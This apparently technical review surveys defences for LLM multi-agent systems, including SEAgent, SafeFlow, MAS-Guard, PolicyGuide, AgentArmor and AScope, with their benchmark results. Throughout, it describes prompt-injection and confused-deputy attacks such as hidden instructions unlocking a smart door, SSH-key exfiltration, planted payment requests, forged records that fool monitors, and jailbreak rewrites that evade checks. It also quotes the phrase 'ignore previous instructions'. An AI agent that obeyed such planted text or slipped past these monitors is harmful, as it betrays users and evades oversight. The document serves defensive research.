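This is a confused deputy problem, in which a party with few privileges gets a more privileged one to act for it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) describes an older form on Android phones, where an app without permission to read the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app.

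They reproduced the problem with language models in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework whose agents broadcast messages to each other. In their scenario, a user installs a third-party web browser app that includes a search agent. The agent has hidden instructions to request, before each search, that someone unlock the front door. It has no tool to unlock the door, but the home's smart lock agent receives the broadcast and unlocks it. An honest search agent can cause the same result if it reads a web page with a planted instruction.

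One possible remedy is to allow an action only if every agent in the chain of instructions has permission for it. This would keep the door locked but also stop the invitations, because the planner has no permission to send e-mail. Delegation is useful because one agent can ask another to do something it can't do itself. The rule therefore has to specify which chains are acceptable.

### Tracing a call back through the agents

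SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' defence, draws a graph of each run as it happens. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and arrows show where information passed from one to another. Each tool call gets its own node, which records the call's arguments. In the smart lock attack, the arrows run from the user to the search agent, then to the smart lock agent and the unlock tool. SEAgent checks this path before the tool runs.

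The nodes carry fixed labels. A tool has five:

- what it acts on (something local, external or physical)
- what it does (read, write or execute)
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its results are trusted or unfiltered
- whether its results are personal or general

Each agent has a trust label, and each database has trust and privacy labels. For the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

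A SEAgent policy has three lines. The table shows the one against confused deputies.

| Line | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | `deny` | Block the call. A policy can also allow it or ask the user. |
| Path | `agent:A -> * -> tool:B` | Look for a route from agent A to tool B through any nodes in between. |
| Rule | `A.integrity=="UNFILTERED"` and `B.sensitivity!="LOW"` | Apply the goal if A is unverified and B's sensitivity is moderate or high. |

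The search agent is unverified and unlocking a door is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call even though the smart lock agent is trusted and has permission to use the tool. If several policies match a call, SEAgent applies the most specific one. If none matches, it allows the call.

At the end of each round, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts so that a web search for one request doesn't count against the next. If a later request needs earlier information, a language model selects the relevant entries from a stored history, and SEAgent restores their connections in the graph.

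No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time on AgentDojo and between 7.2% and 80.0% of the time on InjecAgent, depending on the category. Ji and colleagues tested the policy for confused deputies only on the smart lock case, because there was no large benchmark for such attacks.

Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's false alarms on API-Bank, a set of everyday tool tasks. SEAgent raised none on tasks with one or two tools and wrongly flagged 5.13% of those with three or more. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool in isolation, wrongly flagged 18.31% of the two-tool tasks. SEAgent's two false alarms both occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which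 would remove the alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, including an attacker.

The low false-alarm rate may not hold for other tasks. The policy that raised both alarms blocks sensitive writes after the agent has read unfiltered external data. A similar check stopped Costa and colleagues' basic planner from completing most of AgentDojo's banking tasks. API-Bank probably contains few tasks that depend on external data in this way. Ji and colleagues also ran travel and mortgage tasks with several agents but enforced no policies, so the results don't show how often SEAgent would block a legitimate delegation.

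Another of its policies could block the invitations to the training day, because it denies any e-mail if information has reached the send tool from a tool labelled as returning highly sensitive personal data. A database with salaries would probably be labelled that way. The labels apply to the whole tool, not to each result, so the policy treats a search for nine addresses the same as a search for nine salaries.

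### Holding an action until the whole path is visible

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to the content that agents pass on. It addresses harmful tasks that a planner splits into steps so ordinary that no single agent has reason to refuse.

The defence uses seven labels. Two mark protected sources: sensitive data and credentials. Four mark risky actions: sending data outside, running code, running privileged commands and destroying data. The last marks untrusted content that could take control of a planner or the rules for using tools.

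In their main example, a request tells a workflow to read an SSH configuration file, extract the access token and e-mail it to an outside address:

1. The first agent reads the file. SafeFlow labels the content as sensitive and as a credential.
2. A second agent rewrites the extracted text. The labels stay with the text even though the wording changes.
3. A third agent prepares the e-mail. SafeFlow adds the label for external sending and holds the e-mail back.
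4. The checker follows the path from the file to the e-mail, finds a credential about to leave and cancels the e-mail.

SafeFlow releases a held action only if the task needs it, the target is authorized and the path matches no forbidden pattern. A language model may point to evidence that these conditions are met, but it can't remove a label.

On 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. It wrongly flagged 4.6% to 7.2% of legitimate tasks, depending on the benchmark. The best competing defence let an average of 27.5% of attacks succeed and had more false alarms on every benchmark.

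Dai and colleagues also varied the number of labels.

| Labels | Successful attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.1% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| 14 | 8.9% | 7.4% |
| 7, of which only 3 pass between agents | 22.8% | 6.3% |

The additional labels cover specific risks, such as payments or identifying people in anonymous records. Each increase in the number of labels stopped more attacks and raised slightly more false alarms. The last row shows the effect of dropping labels when one agent hands work to another. Attack success nearly doubled, and false alarms did not fall.

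SafeFlow applies its rules in ordinary code, but language models assign some of the labels and reconstruct what each agent is doing. Attackers can exploit this, and 32.3% of attacks succeeded when they rewrote the requests with a known jailbreak method. SafeFlow also depends on a complete log. If the log doesn't link a file read to a later e-mail, the checker classifies both as harmless.

### What role checks add to local checks

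MAS-Guard combines two layers of checks. The local layer examines what happens inside a single agent, looking for injections in the user's messages and tool results, and for tool calls that don't fit the user's intent.

The second layer covers the whole workflow. The workflow's owner writes an Agent Charter for each agent, which states its objective, capabilities and permitted topics, the formats it may send and receive, and the content it may not handle (such as credentials). A separate configuration lists who may send messages to whom. Ordinary code checks routes, formats and capabilities, while a language model checks topics. MAS-Guard can allow a message, return feedback to the agent, ask the user or block the message. If checks disagree, it applies the strictest response.

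In an example from Kachuee and colleagues, one agent retrieves department statistics from a database and another e-mails a summary. A route rule can stop the database agent from contacting the e-mail service directly, and a topic rule can block a request to send the summary to someone the user hasn't authorized.

They tested the layers separately on six benchmarks, using GPT-5.6-Terra for the agents.

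| Checks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Routes, formats and capabilities | 26.4% |
| Topics | 21.7% |
| Local | 7.8% |
| Local, plus routes, formats and capabilities | 7.7% |
| Local, plus topics | 5.1% |
| All | 4.8% |

The checks most like the invented role table stopped almost no attacks. Kachuee and colleagues explain that many attacks use permitted routes and valid formats, as the salary request did by going through the planner. In one of their runs, an attacker posing as an e-learning director expanded a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The request passed the local, format and capability checks, and only the topic check blocked it.

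The topic check helps more in multi-agent workflows than the averages suggest, because more than half of the attacks targeted single agents, which cannot delegate. On ACIArena, a benchmark in which attacks spread from agent to agent, local checks reduced attack success only from 24.0% to 23.8%. Adding the topic check cut it to 12.0%.

With all the checks on, the average score on legitimate tasks fell from 50.0% to 48.4%. However, these charters fitted the tests unusually well, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them from the benchmarks' documentation and sample tasks. For the privacy benchmark AgentLeak, the policy even listed the allowed and forbidden fields. The topic check still blocked a legitimate AgentLeak request for a document containing only authorized fields, because it classified the request as excessive data collection.

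### Departures before the first state-changing call

A role may also prescribe the order of an agent's steps. For example, a telephone company might require its support agent to identify the customer, diagnose the fault, suggest a fix and then check that it worked. An agent that skips the diagnosis can still use only its permitted sources and sinks.

Many guards run only when an agent is about to change something, such as a customer's account. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, argue that this misses earlier departures from the procedure, when the agent gathers evidence, instructs the customer or chooses a branch. In telephone support, customers often change the settings on their own phones, so the agent may never make a tool call that triggers the guard.

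They prove a condition for catching every departure. Let *D* be the set of points at which an agent that has followed the procedure so far could first depart from it. Let *C* be the points in *D* at which a checker runs before the agent acts. A perfect checker can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure only if

$$C = D.$$

If the checker misses any of these points, the agent can deviate there, and no later check can make the run valid again. Guarding state-changing calls is therefore enough only if every possible first deviation is a state-changing call.

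PolicyGuide turns a company's written policy into a graph of steps and decisions. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second language model locates the conversation in the graph and gives the agent the next required step. Facts count only if a tool result confirms them, so a customer can't qualify for a refund just by claiming to be eligible.

Kang and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker. The table shows the share of tasks the agent got right in all four attempts.

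| Domain | No guard | Guard on state-changing calls | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The retail gain wasn't statistically significant. Telecom had by far the largest gain, and rules about the order of steps make up 54.0% of its policy's requirements, compared with under 5% in the other two policies.

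An agent can reach the right outcome without following the procedure, so two of the researchers also wrote out the required order of events for 40 telecom tasks. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of runs reached the right outcome while following the required order, compared with 13.1% with the guard on state-changing calls and 17.5% with no guard.

The improvement seems to depend on giving the checker an explicit record of the agent's place in the procedure, since earlier checks alone don't explain it. Kang and colleagues also ran a version that checked at the same moments as full PolicyGuide but worked from the policy's text instead of the graph. It scored 35.0% on the 40 telecom tasks, compared with 67.5% for full PolicyGuide and 32.5% for the guard on state-changing calls.

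PolicyGuide doesn't enforce the condition it is based on. It blocks the first unauthorized state-changing call after a customer's message, but it allows the call if the agent ignores its advice and tries again. It also doesn't run before every message or instruction from the agent, so the agent can still deviate between checks.

### Checking the design before a run

Some role errors are visible in a workflow's code. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database and its backups. Nobody had attacked the agent, but its credential had too many privileges and the workflow didn't require a person to confirm the deletion.

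Their analyser, APSIS, translates workflows from different frameworks into a common graph of steps, data and shared state. It adds labels for each step's behaviour and then searches for twelve kinds of bug. One concerns agents that should only coordinate others. In simplified form, its main rule is

$$\mathrm{Flag}(v) \Leftarrow \mathrm{Manager}(v) \wedge \mathrm{HasTools}(v).$$

If a developer gave the planner in the invitation workflow its own send tool, this rule could flag the mistake before the first run. Another detector finds misplaced approval steps, such as one where a person must approve work before any agent has done it.

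Chen and colleagues built a test set of 135 buggy workflows and their corrected versions from public bug reports. On this set, APSIS had 91% precision and 84% recall, and took 0.7 seconds per workflow. It also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows. These figures cover all twelve kinds of bug, including endless loops and mismatched data formats, so they don't show how well APSIS detects role errors. Half the workflows in the test set are buggy, so precision would be lower where bugs are rarer.

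APSIS looks for design flaws, not prompt injections. This kind of analysis can show a path from the staff database to outgoing mail, but the workflow needs that path to send the invitations. Whether the path carries addresses or salaries depends on the run. If the code chooses a route at run time, APSIS errs towards reporting a possible problem, which avoids missing bugs but can add false alarms.

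### When a useful delegation isn't in the table

Developers often use several agents because they can't predict every step of a job. If one of the nine invitations bounces because a colleague's address has changed, the mail sender could request the new one from the data reader and try again. But the role table forbids this, because the request would take the same route as the salary request in the attack.

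The mail sender could go through the planner instead, but the confused deputy attack also used that route. A narrower rule could let the mail sender ask only for one colleague's work address. That would separate the two requests, but the developer would have to foresee bounced e-mails and every similar case.

The tests of SEAgent and MAS-Guard reveal little about how often this problem occurs. It could be worse in a new workflow, where the developer has no sample tasks like the ones MAS-Guard's charters are based on. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive charters can block legitimate work.

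Both systems offer ways to loosen a rule. The owner of a MAS-Guard workflow can let messages on unlisted routes pass or have them trigger feedback to the agent. MAS-Guard also has a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. SEAgent can ask the user about a call and save the answer as a permanent exception for that path. If the exception records only the path, a user who approves the request for a colleague's new address also approves the next request for salaries.

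## Checking a whole run rather than a single action

A tool call can be harmless in one run and harmful in another, depending on what happened earlier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two AgentDojo banking runs with the same three calls. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays an account listed in the past transactions. In the attacked run, an e-mail contains a planted request for money, and the agent pays an account that appears only in that e-mail.

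A check on the payment alone can't tell these runs apart, because an account number doesn't show where it came from. A check on the trace (the record of a run's messages, tool calls and effects) can look back. Kekatos and colleagues write such checks in a logic that can refer to the past. Their rule for payments amounts to

$$\Box\,\forall p.\;\bigl(\mathrm{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathrm{known\_payee}(p)\bigr).$$

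At every point in the run (□), the agent may pay *p* only if *p* has already appeared (♦) in the account data as someone the user has dealt with.

They applied the known-payee rule to recorded GPT-4o runs and compared it with a simpler rule that requires approval before any payment. AgentDojo's user sends a single message at the start and can't approve anything later, so the simpler rule in effect flags every payment. It caught 79.2% of the successful banking attacks and flagged 11 of the 25 legitimate runs. The known-payee rule caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged six legitimate runs.

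But an attacker may be able to write to the history that the rule relies on. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record and named the attacker, 94% of the flagged payments passed the check. They fixed this by accepting a payee only from a lookup that the agent itself had made. The planted line then stopped working, and the detection and false-alarm rates didn't change. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get through. Few systems guard against tampering with the record itself. Wang and colleagues' survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, found little reporting of traces that would reveal later changes.

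Rules about the order of calls also don't account for what a text means. On R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, five general rules of this kind flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe records involved misinformation, bad advice or private details in ordinary messages. Two other systems, AgentArmor and AScope, therefore also use a language model to analyze the trace.

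### Treating a trace as a program

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, analyse a trace with methods that software engineers use to find bugs in code. Before each tool call, AgentArmor turns the run so far into three graphs:

- The control-flow graph records the order of events. It has separate nodes for prompts, the model's reasoning, the name of each tool, each argument and each result.
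- The data-flow graph records how data moves between them, including movements inside a tool. For example, a tool that copies a code repository creates a folder on the user's computer, which the trace may not mention. AgentArmor gets this information from a registry that describes each tool's inputs, outputs and side effects.
- The program dependence graph combines the data flows with the reasons for each action.

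An analyser can read dependencies directly from ordinary code. An agent's reasons are in natural language, so AgentArmor uses a language model to infer which earlier messages led to each tool call and each argument. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a reminder to a meeting's attendees, and the agent first looks up their addresses. The choice of the e-mail tool depends on the user's request, while the recipients depend on the lookup.

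AgentArmor then gives every node a type with a confidentiality level, an integrity level and sometimes a rule, such as one that allows only a certain group to receive a file. The registry supplies the types of known tools and data. Any other node takes the join of the types of the nodes it depends on. Finally, a checker follows each edge of the graph and stops the run if confidential data flows to a less confidential place or untrusted data influences something that requires trust.

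AgentArmor reduces label creep because a tool call takes on the labels of only the inputs that the language model identifies as relevant, not of everything in the context. However, AgentArmor can't guarantee that it will catch every violation, because if the language model overlooks a dependency, the label doesn't reach the tool call and the checker may approve a violation.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo with nine kinds of attack. With GPT-4o, it detected 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and its false-alarm rate averaged 2.6%. With GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 85% and 8%. Without attacks, the agent completed 72% of the tasks with AgentArmor, one percentage point fewer than with no defence. These figures are approximate, since the paper elsewhere gives the detection rate as 95.75%. AgentArmor took about 21 seconds, more than two thirds of which was spent building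 the graphs.

AgentArmor detected only 40% of "direct" attacks, although these rarely succeeded even without it. In a typical failure, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice, and an attacker has added an instruction to the notice. AgentArmor treats the notice as trusted because the user told the agent to follow it. When Wang and colleagues tried a setting that never lets the agent act on instructions in a file, AgentArmor stopped more attacks but raised more false alarms and blocked more legitimate tasks. Tracing an instruction to the notice in the graph doesn't reveal whether the user would have wanted the agent to follow it.

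### Combining agent logs with operating-system logs

A trace from the agent's own software can leave out much of what happens on the computer. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that it may omit the actions of generated scripts and the programs they start. If an agent runs a script, for example, the trace may contain only the command and the script's printed output. The operating system's kernel, which controls access to files and the network, can record which files the script opened and which addresses it contacted, but it doesn't record what the user asked for.

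AScope, Cai and colleagues' detector, combines agent logs with system logs. In one of their test cases, an agent visits a malicious web page with hidden instructions and passes them to a planning agent. The planning agent has a third agent write a script and a fourth run it. A shell process then reads the computer's private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines, and sends it to an outside address. The agent log shows how the web page led to the script, while the system log shows the key being read and sent.

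AScope matches agent events with system events by time and gives each file, process or address the same name in both logs. It then builds a graph in which each event has five parts:

$$e = (l, s, r, o, t).$$

Here *l* is the log that recorded the event, *s* is whoever or whatever acted, *r* is the kind of action, *o* is its object and *t* is the time. For example, the system log might record that a shell process read a key file at 10:02. AScope links events that depend on each other into paths, which Cai and colleagues call trajectories.

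Such a path can reveal a violation even if each step is routine. In another of their examples, an outside e-mail contains a malicious instruction. A planning agent asks a data agent for staff addresses from a database, and another agent sends messages to those addresses through Gmail. An invitation to a training day could involve the same database query and internal e-mails, but here the path leads back to the outside e-mail, which shows that the mailing is phishing.

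### Finding sensitive data and ranking the paths

A single test scenario had about 2,000 log entries, so AScope ranks the paths before a language model examines the most suspicious ones. The ranking starts with entities, which are pieces of text such as a password, an e-mail address or a shell command. A language model extracts them from the logs using five categories: identity and privacy, credentials and secrets, systems and infrastructure, code, and sensitive files.

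Each entity *y* gets a sensitivity score:

$$s(y) = b(c, sc) + \sum_{k} \delta_k \,\mathbb{I}[\pi_k(y,x)].$$

The base value *b* depends on the category *c* and subcategory *sc*. Cai and colleagues set these values by hand-rating sample records. Passwords average 0.96, keys 0.93, contact details 0.68 and network settings 0.57. The sum adds δₖ for each warning sign *k* in the surrounding text *x*. The signs are a pattern typical of secrets, a random-looking string, a sensitive file path and an external destination.

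AScope then scores each event:

$$w(e_i) = \Bigl(\sum_{y \in \mathcal{E}(e_i)} s(y)\Bigr)\cdot \alpha_{r_i}\cdot \bigl(1 + \beta\,\mathbb{I}[d(o_i)\notin\mathcal{T}]\bigr).$$

To score an event, the method adds up the sensitivity of the event's entities and multiplies the sum by a weight α for the kind of action. This weight is 0.31 for messages between agents, 0.57 for starting or ending a process, 0.78 for network transfers and 0.79 for file access. The factor with β raises the score if the destination *d*(*o*) isn't in the set of trusted destinations 𝒯.

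Finally, AScope adds the scores of all *m* events on a path, giving less weight to older ones:

$$\mathrm{Score}(H) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,t_m - t_i}\, w(e_i), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

The table applies these formulas to a simplified theft of an SSH key. The base value and the action weights come from the paper. The times and the other settings are invented for illustration, with β set to 0.5, γ set to 0.9 per minute, and 0.1 added for each warning sign. The key shows three warning signs both when the shell reads it and when it sends it, so its sensitivity is 0.93 + 0.3 = 1.23 each time.

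| Event | Minutes before the end | Sensitivity | Action weight | Destination factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner tells an agent to start the task | 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| A shell process reads the key | 2 | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| The process sends the key to an unknown address | 0 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 1.44 |
| Total | | | | | 2.23 |

Under the same settings, a legitimate invitation with nine staff addresses scores much higher. The addresses have a combined sensitivity of 9 × 0.68 = 6.12. Suppose the data reader returns them to the planner two minutes before the end, the planner passes them to the mail sender a minute later, and the invitation then goes out through a trusted mail server. The three steps contribute 1.54, 1.71 and 4.77, for a total of 8.02.

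On these numbers, an ordinary invitation ranks well above the theft of a key, because the formula adds up every entity. This doesn't cause a false alarm by itself, since the language model still has to judge the path. But in a busy office, long lists of addresses could push a theft too far down the ranking for the model to examine it. Using only the most sensitive entity in each event would avoid this, but the theft of one address would then rank as high as the theft of a thousand.

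The formula has the opposite problem with actions that involve no sensitive entities, which always score zero. If an agent books the wrong meeting room and the log contains no names or other listed entities, the score gives AScope no basis for ranking the booking highly, even though it departs from the user's request.

### Testing AScope's three policies

The highest-ranked paths go to another language model, called the supervisor, which applies three policies. It returns a yes or no and a short explanation that must cite evidence, such as a tool or a file path.

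| Policy | Condition for a violation |
|---|---|
| Intent consistency | The path doesn't fit the specification of what the user wants |
| Data confidentiality | The set of sensitive entities and the set of untrusted destinations have a member in common |
| Control-flow integrity | A source has less privilege than a target |

The confidentiality condition needs some interpretation. Cai and colleagues write it as

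$$s_{\mathrm{sens}} \cap o_{\mathrm{ext}} \neq \emptyset,$$

where the first set contains the path's entities with a sensitivity of at least 0.7, and the second contains its untrusted destinations. A password is never a destination, so the two sets have nothing in common when an agent sends a password to an attacker. Read literally, the rule misses the theft. It could even flag the wrong thing. Network addresses are entities too, so an unknown address with a few warning signs might belong to both sets, whether or not the agent sent anything secret to it.

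The intended rule is probably that a path violates the policy if both sets have at least one member. This would catch the theft, but it would also flag legitimate work. Suppose an agent uses a password to log in to a company database and then downloads a public exchange rate from a website that isn't on the trusted list. If both events are on the same path, the path contains a sensitive entity and an untrusted destination, so it would be flagged even though the password never went to the website.

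A more precise rule would require the same event to carry the entity to the destination:

$$\exists\, e_i \in H,\; y \in \mathcal{E}(e_i):\quad s(y) \ge 0.7 \;\wedge\; d(o_i) \notin \mathcal{T}.$$

This would allow the download and still catch the theft of the key. However, it would miss a secret that the agent had encoded or paraphrased so that the extraction model no longer recognized it.

Both versions also exempt trusted destinations. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) shows the risk with tests in which an agent has to upload a status report to an approved service and a planted instruction tells it to add a secret to the upload. A rule that checked only the destination let the secret through. A rule that blocked any upload containing a complete line from a protected file still missed two attacks, which sent the secret value without the rest of its line.

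The threshold of 0.7 creates another gap. Contact details average 0.68, so the staff addresses in the phishing example count as sensitive only if a warning sign raises their score. Cai and colleagues chose 0.7 because it gave the best results on a small validation set, with 78% precision and 100% recall. A threshold of 0.6 did almost as well, with 77% precision and the same recall, and would include an address with the average score. At 0.8, recall fell to 42%.

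The privilege condition is too broad if taken literally. A language model estimates the privilege level of each agent, process and file, and the condition is met when a source has less privilege than its target. This covers a confused deputy, such as the search agent in the smart lock attack, but also ordinary delegation. In the invitation workflow, the planner can't open the staff database, so it asks a data reader that can. The rule would flag this request unless it also checked whether the planner is allowed to instruct the data reader, which a role table could specify.

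AScope normally creates the intent policy's specification once per session, from the user's first request and the agent's declared plan. If the agent writes its plan after reading a planted instruction, the policy could permit the attacker's goal. If the user asks for something else later in the session, the new task could look like a departure from the original one. An operator can also replace the specification with a hand-written template.

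The supervisor receives the policies as written instructions and doesn't calculate these conditions as a program would. The instructions also tell it to ignore routine operations such as saving code changes. It may therefore allow delegation that the printed rule would flag. This could lower the false-alarm rate, but it means the formulas don't determine which paths AScope flags.

### How AScope performed

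Cai and colleagues first tested how well language models extracted sensitive entities, with and without the list of categories. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6 Flash without the list | 42.6% | 72.1% | 53.6% |
| Gemini-3.6 Flash with the list | 72.5% | 54.4% | 62.2% |
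| GPT-5.6 Sol without the list | 34.7% | 85.3% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the list | 62.5% | 58.8% | 60.6% |

With the list, the models marked far fewer harmless entities as sensitive, but they also missed over 40% of the sensitive ones. A missed entity adds nothing to a path's score and can't trigger the confidentiality rule. For a leak detector, lower precision might be a smaller problem than missed entities, because later stages can dismiss a harmless entity but can't recover a missed one.

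To test the whole system, Cai and colleagues built ten attack scenarios in five applications and recorded agent and system logs. They marked by hand which nodes (agents, processes, files and addresses) and which complete paths belonged to each attack.

| What AScope had to find | Marked by hand | Found | Missed | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 72 | 55 | 17 | 2 | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
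| Paths | 23 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 81.3% | 56.5% | 66.7% |

The results for individual scenarios add up to four false paths, so the total of three may be a mistake. With four, the F1 for paths would be 65.0%.

AScope was better at finding the parts of an attack than at reconstructing how they fitted together, partly because it sometimes merges paths that meet at the same node, which the scoring counts as missing a path. A merged path might still show an investigator which file leaked, but it would be less useful for finding out which of two web pages started the attack.

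In these scenarios, the graph connecting the events contributed most to the results, and much more than the exact wording of the three policies. When the same language model applied the same policies to the raw logs, F1 for nodes fell from 85.3% to 21.9%. Removing entity extraction lowered F1 to 62.0%, and removing the final policy analysis lowered it only to 78.3%.

But every scenario contained an attack, so the evaluation didn't measure how often AScope would flag an invitation, a software update or a payroll run with no attacker involved. The two false nodes show only that it rarely marked unrelated parts of an attacked run. The system logs also came from a single Windows computer, and ten scenarios are too few to cover the variety of ordinary work.

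AScope took between 52 and 197 seconds per scenario, depending on the language model. Building the graph took under 20 milliseconds, and nearly all the remaining time went to extracting entities and judging paths. This is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to approve each tool call. Other systems that examine complete runs have the same limitation. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes a detector that classifies a session only after its last tool call, and recommends it for audits rather than for blocking actions.

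### Mistaking exposure for success

Cai and colleagues also compared AScope with AlignmentCheck, the LlamaFirewall component that looks for actions unrelated to the user's request. They used published AgentDojo runs in which an attacker had planted an instruction. Both detectors received the same agent logs, without system logs, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. A run counted as compromised only if the attacker had achieved their goal according to AgentDojo's own checker. Of the 645 runs that both detectors processed, 288 were compromised.

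| | AlignmentCheck | AScope |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised runs caught | 284 of 288 (98.6%) | 284 of 288 (98.6%) |
| Other runs flagged | 35 of 357 (9.8%) | 81 of 357 (22.7%) |
| Other Slack runs flagged | 2 of 29 (6.9%) | 18 of 29 (62.1%) |
| Precision | 89.0% | 77.8% |

The detectors disagreed on 46 runs. AScope flagged all of them and AlignmentCheck flagged none, but the attack had failed in every one. AScope's more elaborate analysis therefore caught no additional attacks on this benchmark and raised more than twice as many false alarms as AlignmentCheck. The Slack figure is the most striking, although it comes from only 29 runs.

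Cai and colleagues conclude that when AScope has only the agent logs, it has trouble telling whether an attack succeeded or the agent was only exposed to it. If an agent reads a malicious message, ignores it and finishes the user's task, its trace still contains the malicious text, which AScope's supervisor may treat as evidence of a violation. The supervisor's instructions list phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" as a sign that an agent has departed from the user's intent. Listing these phrases helps the supervisor find attacks, but focuses it on the text an agent read rather than on the agent's actions, which the policy covers.

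Chennabasappa and colleagues designed AlignmentCheck to withhold tool outputs from its judge, which could explain why it raised fewer false alarms. However, the comparison supposedly gave both detectors the same evidence, so the difference may come from their instructions instead.

The 9.8% and 22.7% figures don't estimate how often these detectors would flag everyday work, where most runs contain no attack. An office with few planted messages would probably see fewer false alarms of this kind, but it would also have far fewer real violations, which lowers precision.

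Other detectors make the same mistake. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tested detectors that examine a model's internal activity. PIShield and J-Lens, which look for an injection, were better at recognizing failed attacks than successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures whether an injection diverts the model's attention, was better at recognizing successful attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examined a sample of a detector's errors in predicting fully successful attacks on e-mail agents. In half of them, the attack had stopped partway.

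Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small model to make this distinction explicitly. DriftNet reads a finished trace and gives every step one of four labels:

- benign, if the step serves the user's task
- injection point, if its result contains an instruction that the agent later follows
- hijacked, if the step serves the attacker
- failed injection, if the agent reads a planted instruction and resists it

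An operator can also use these labels to identify which actions to undo. This is useful because, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) points out, some actions in a malicious run still serve the user.

In tests, DriftNet flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an attack. It flagged 2.9% of legitimate runs that were designed to look suspicious, and its F1 for whole runs was 98.3%. But all the data came from one synthetic generator. A regularity in the dataset's invented people and organizations lets a simple lookup reach 86% accuracy, and DriftNet may have learned to use it too. The results show that a detector can learn the distinction, but real traces could be much harder to classify.

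It isn't always clear whether a run should raise an alarm. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a run in which the agent's commands start to follow the planted instruction. A language-model judge classifies the run as compromised, but a separate check finds no stolen data, changed password or malicious code. An alarm on this run would be false under a rule against leaks, but it may be correct under a rule that the agent must keep to the user's request, because the agent had begun to follow someone else's instruction. AgentDojo's checker tests only whether the attacker succeeded, so a few of AScope's 81 "false alarms" could have flagged real departures from the user's request.

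### What system logs could settle

Cai and colleagues suggest that system logs could help distinguish agents that were merely exposed to an attack from agents that carried it out. Suppose a web page tells an agent to send away the user's SSH key. A complete system log should contain no access to the key if the agent ignores the instruction, but should show a process reading the file and connecting to an outside address if the agent obeys. The ten scenarios don't test this idea because they include no runs in which the agent resisted the attack.

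System logs would help less with the Slack runs, because an agent opens an encrypted connection to the same Slack server whether it posts in the right channel or posts a secret in the wrong one. To tell these cases apart, the checker needs the message contents and channel name, which are already in the agent log.

Matching the logs by time can also fail. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent adds a malicious script to a computer's list of hourly jobs. An hour later, after the agent has stopped, the system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. An earlier tool, *AgentSight* (2025), watches the programs that an agent starts and links them to the model's messages partly by how close together they occur. Bao and colleagues report that *AgentSight* would miss the link in this attack, because the agent didn't start the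 scheduler and too much time had passed.

AgentLoupe instead labels each exchange with the model and tracks the label along with the data. When a labelled program writes a file, the file gets the label. Any program that later opens the file also gets the label, even if that program is unrelated to the agent. AgentLoupe also reads messages to the model before encryption and replies after decryption, so it can connect the hourly job to the conversation that caused it.

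Labels that spread through files can also build up until they cover most of the computer. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. In tests, it traced the hourly job and a second attack, which spread from one session to another through a file of agent instructions. It slowed the agent by at most 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often it links unrelated events or misses real connections.

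Even a complete log of effects has to be read correctly. Singh and Srinivasa judged their tests by the files that changed and the data that reached their own servers, not by the defences' reports of what they had blocked. Their automatic check still missed three disclosures whose contents they could recover only by decoding the messages afterwards.

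## Measuring false alarms and tracing their causes

A policy's measured false-alarm rate depends on what the tester counts and which legitimate runs the test includes, so two tests of the same policy can give very different rates without either being wrong.

### Calls, runs and paths

A checker can flag a single call, a whole run or, like AScope, a path through a run. Developers of a tool that blocks calls may report its false-alarm rate per call, but users will care more about the rate per run, because one wrongly blocked call can stop a task.

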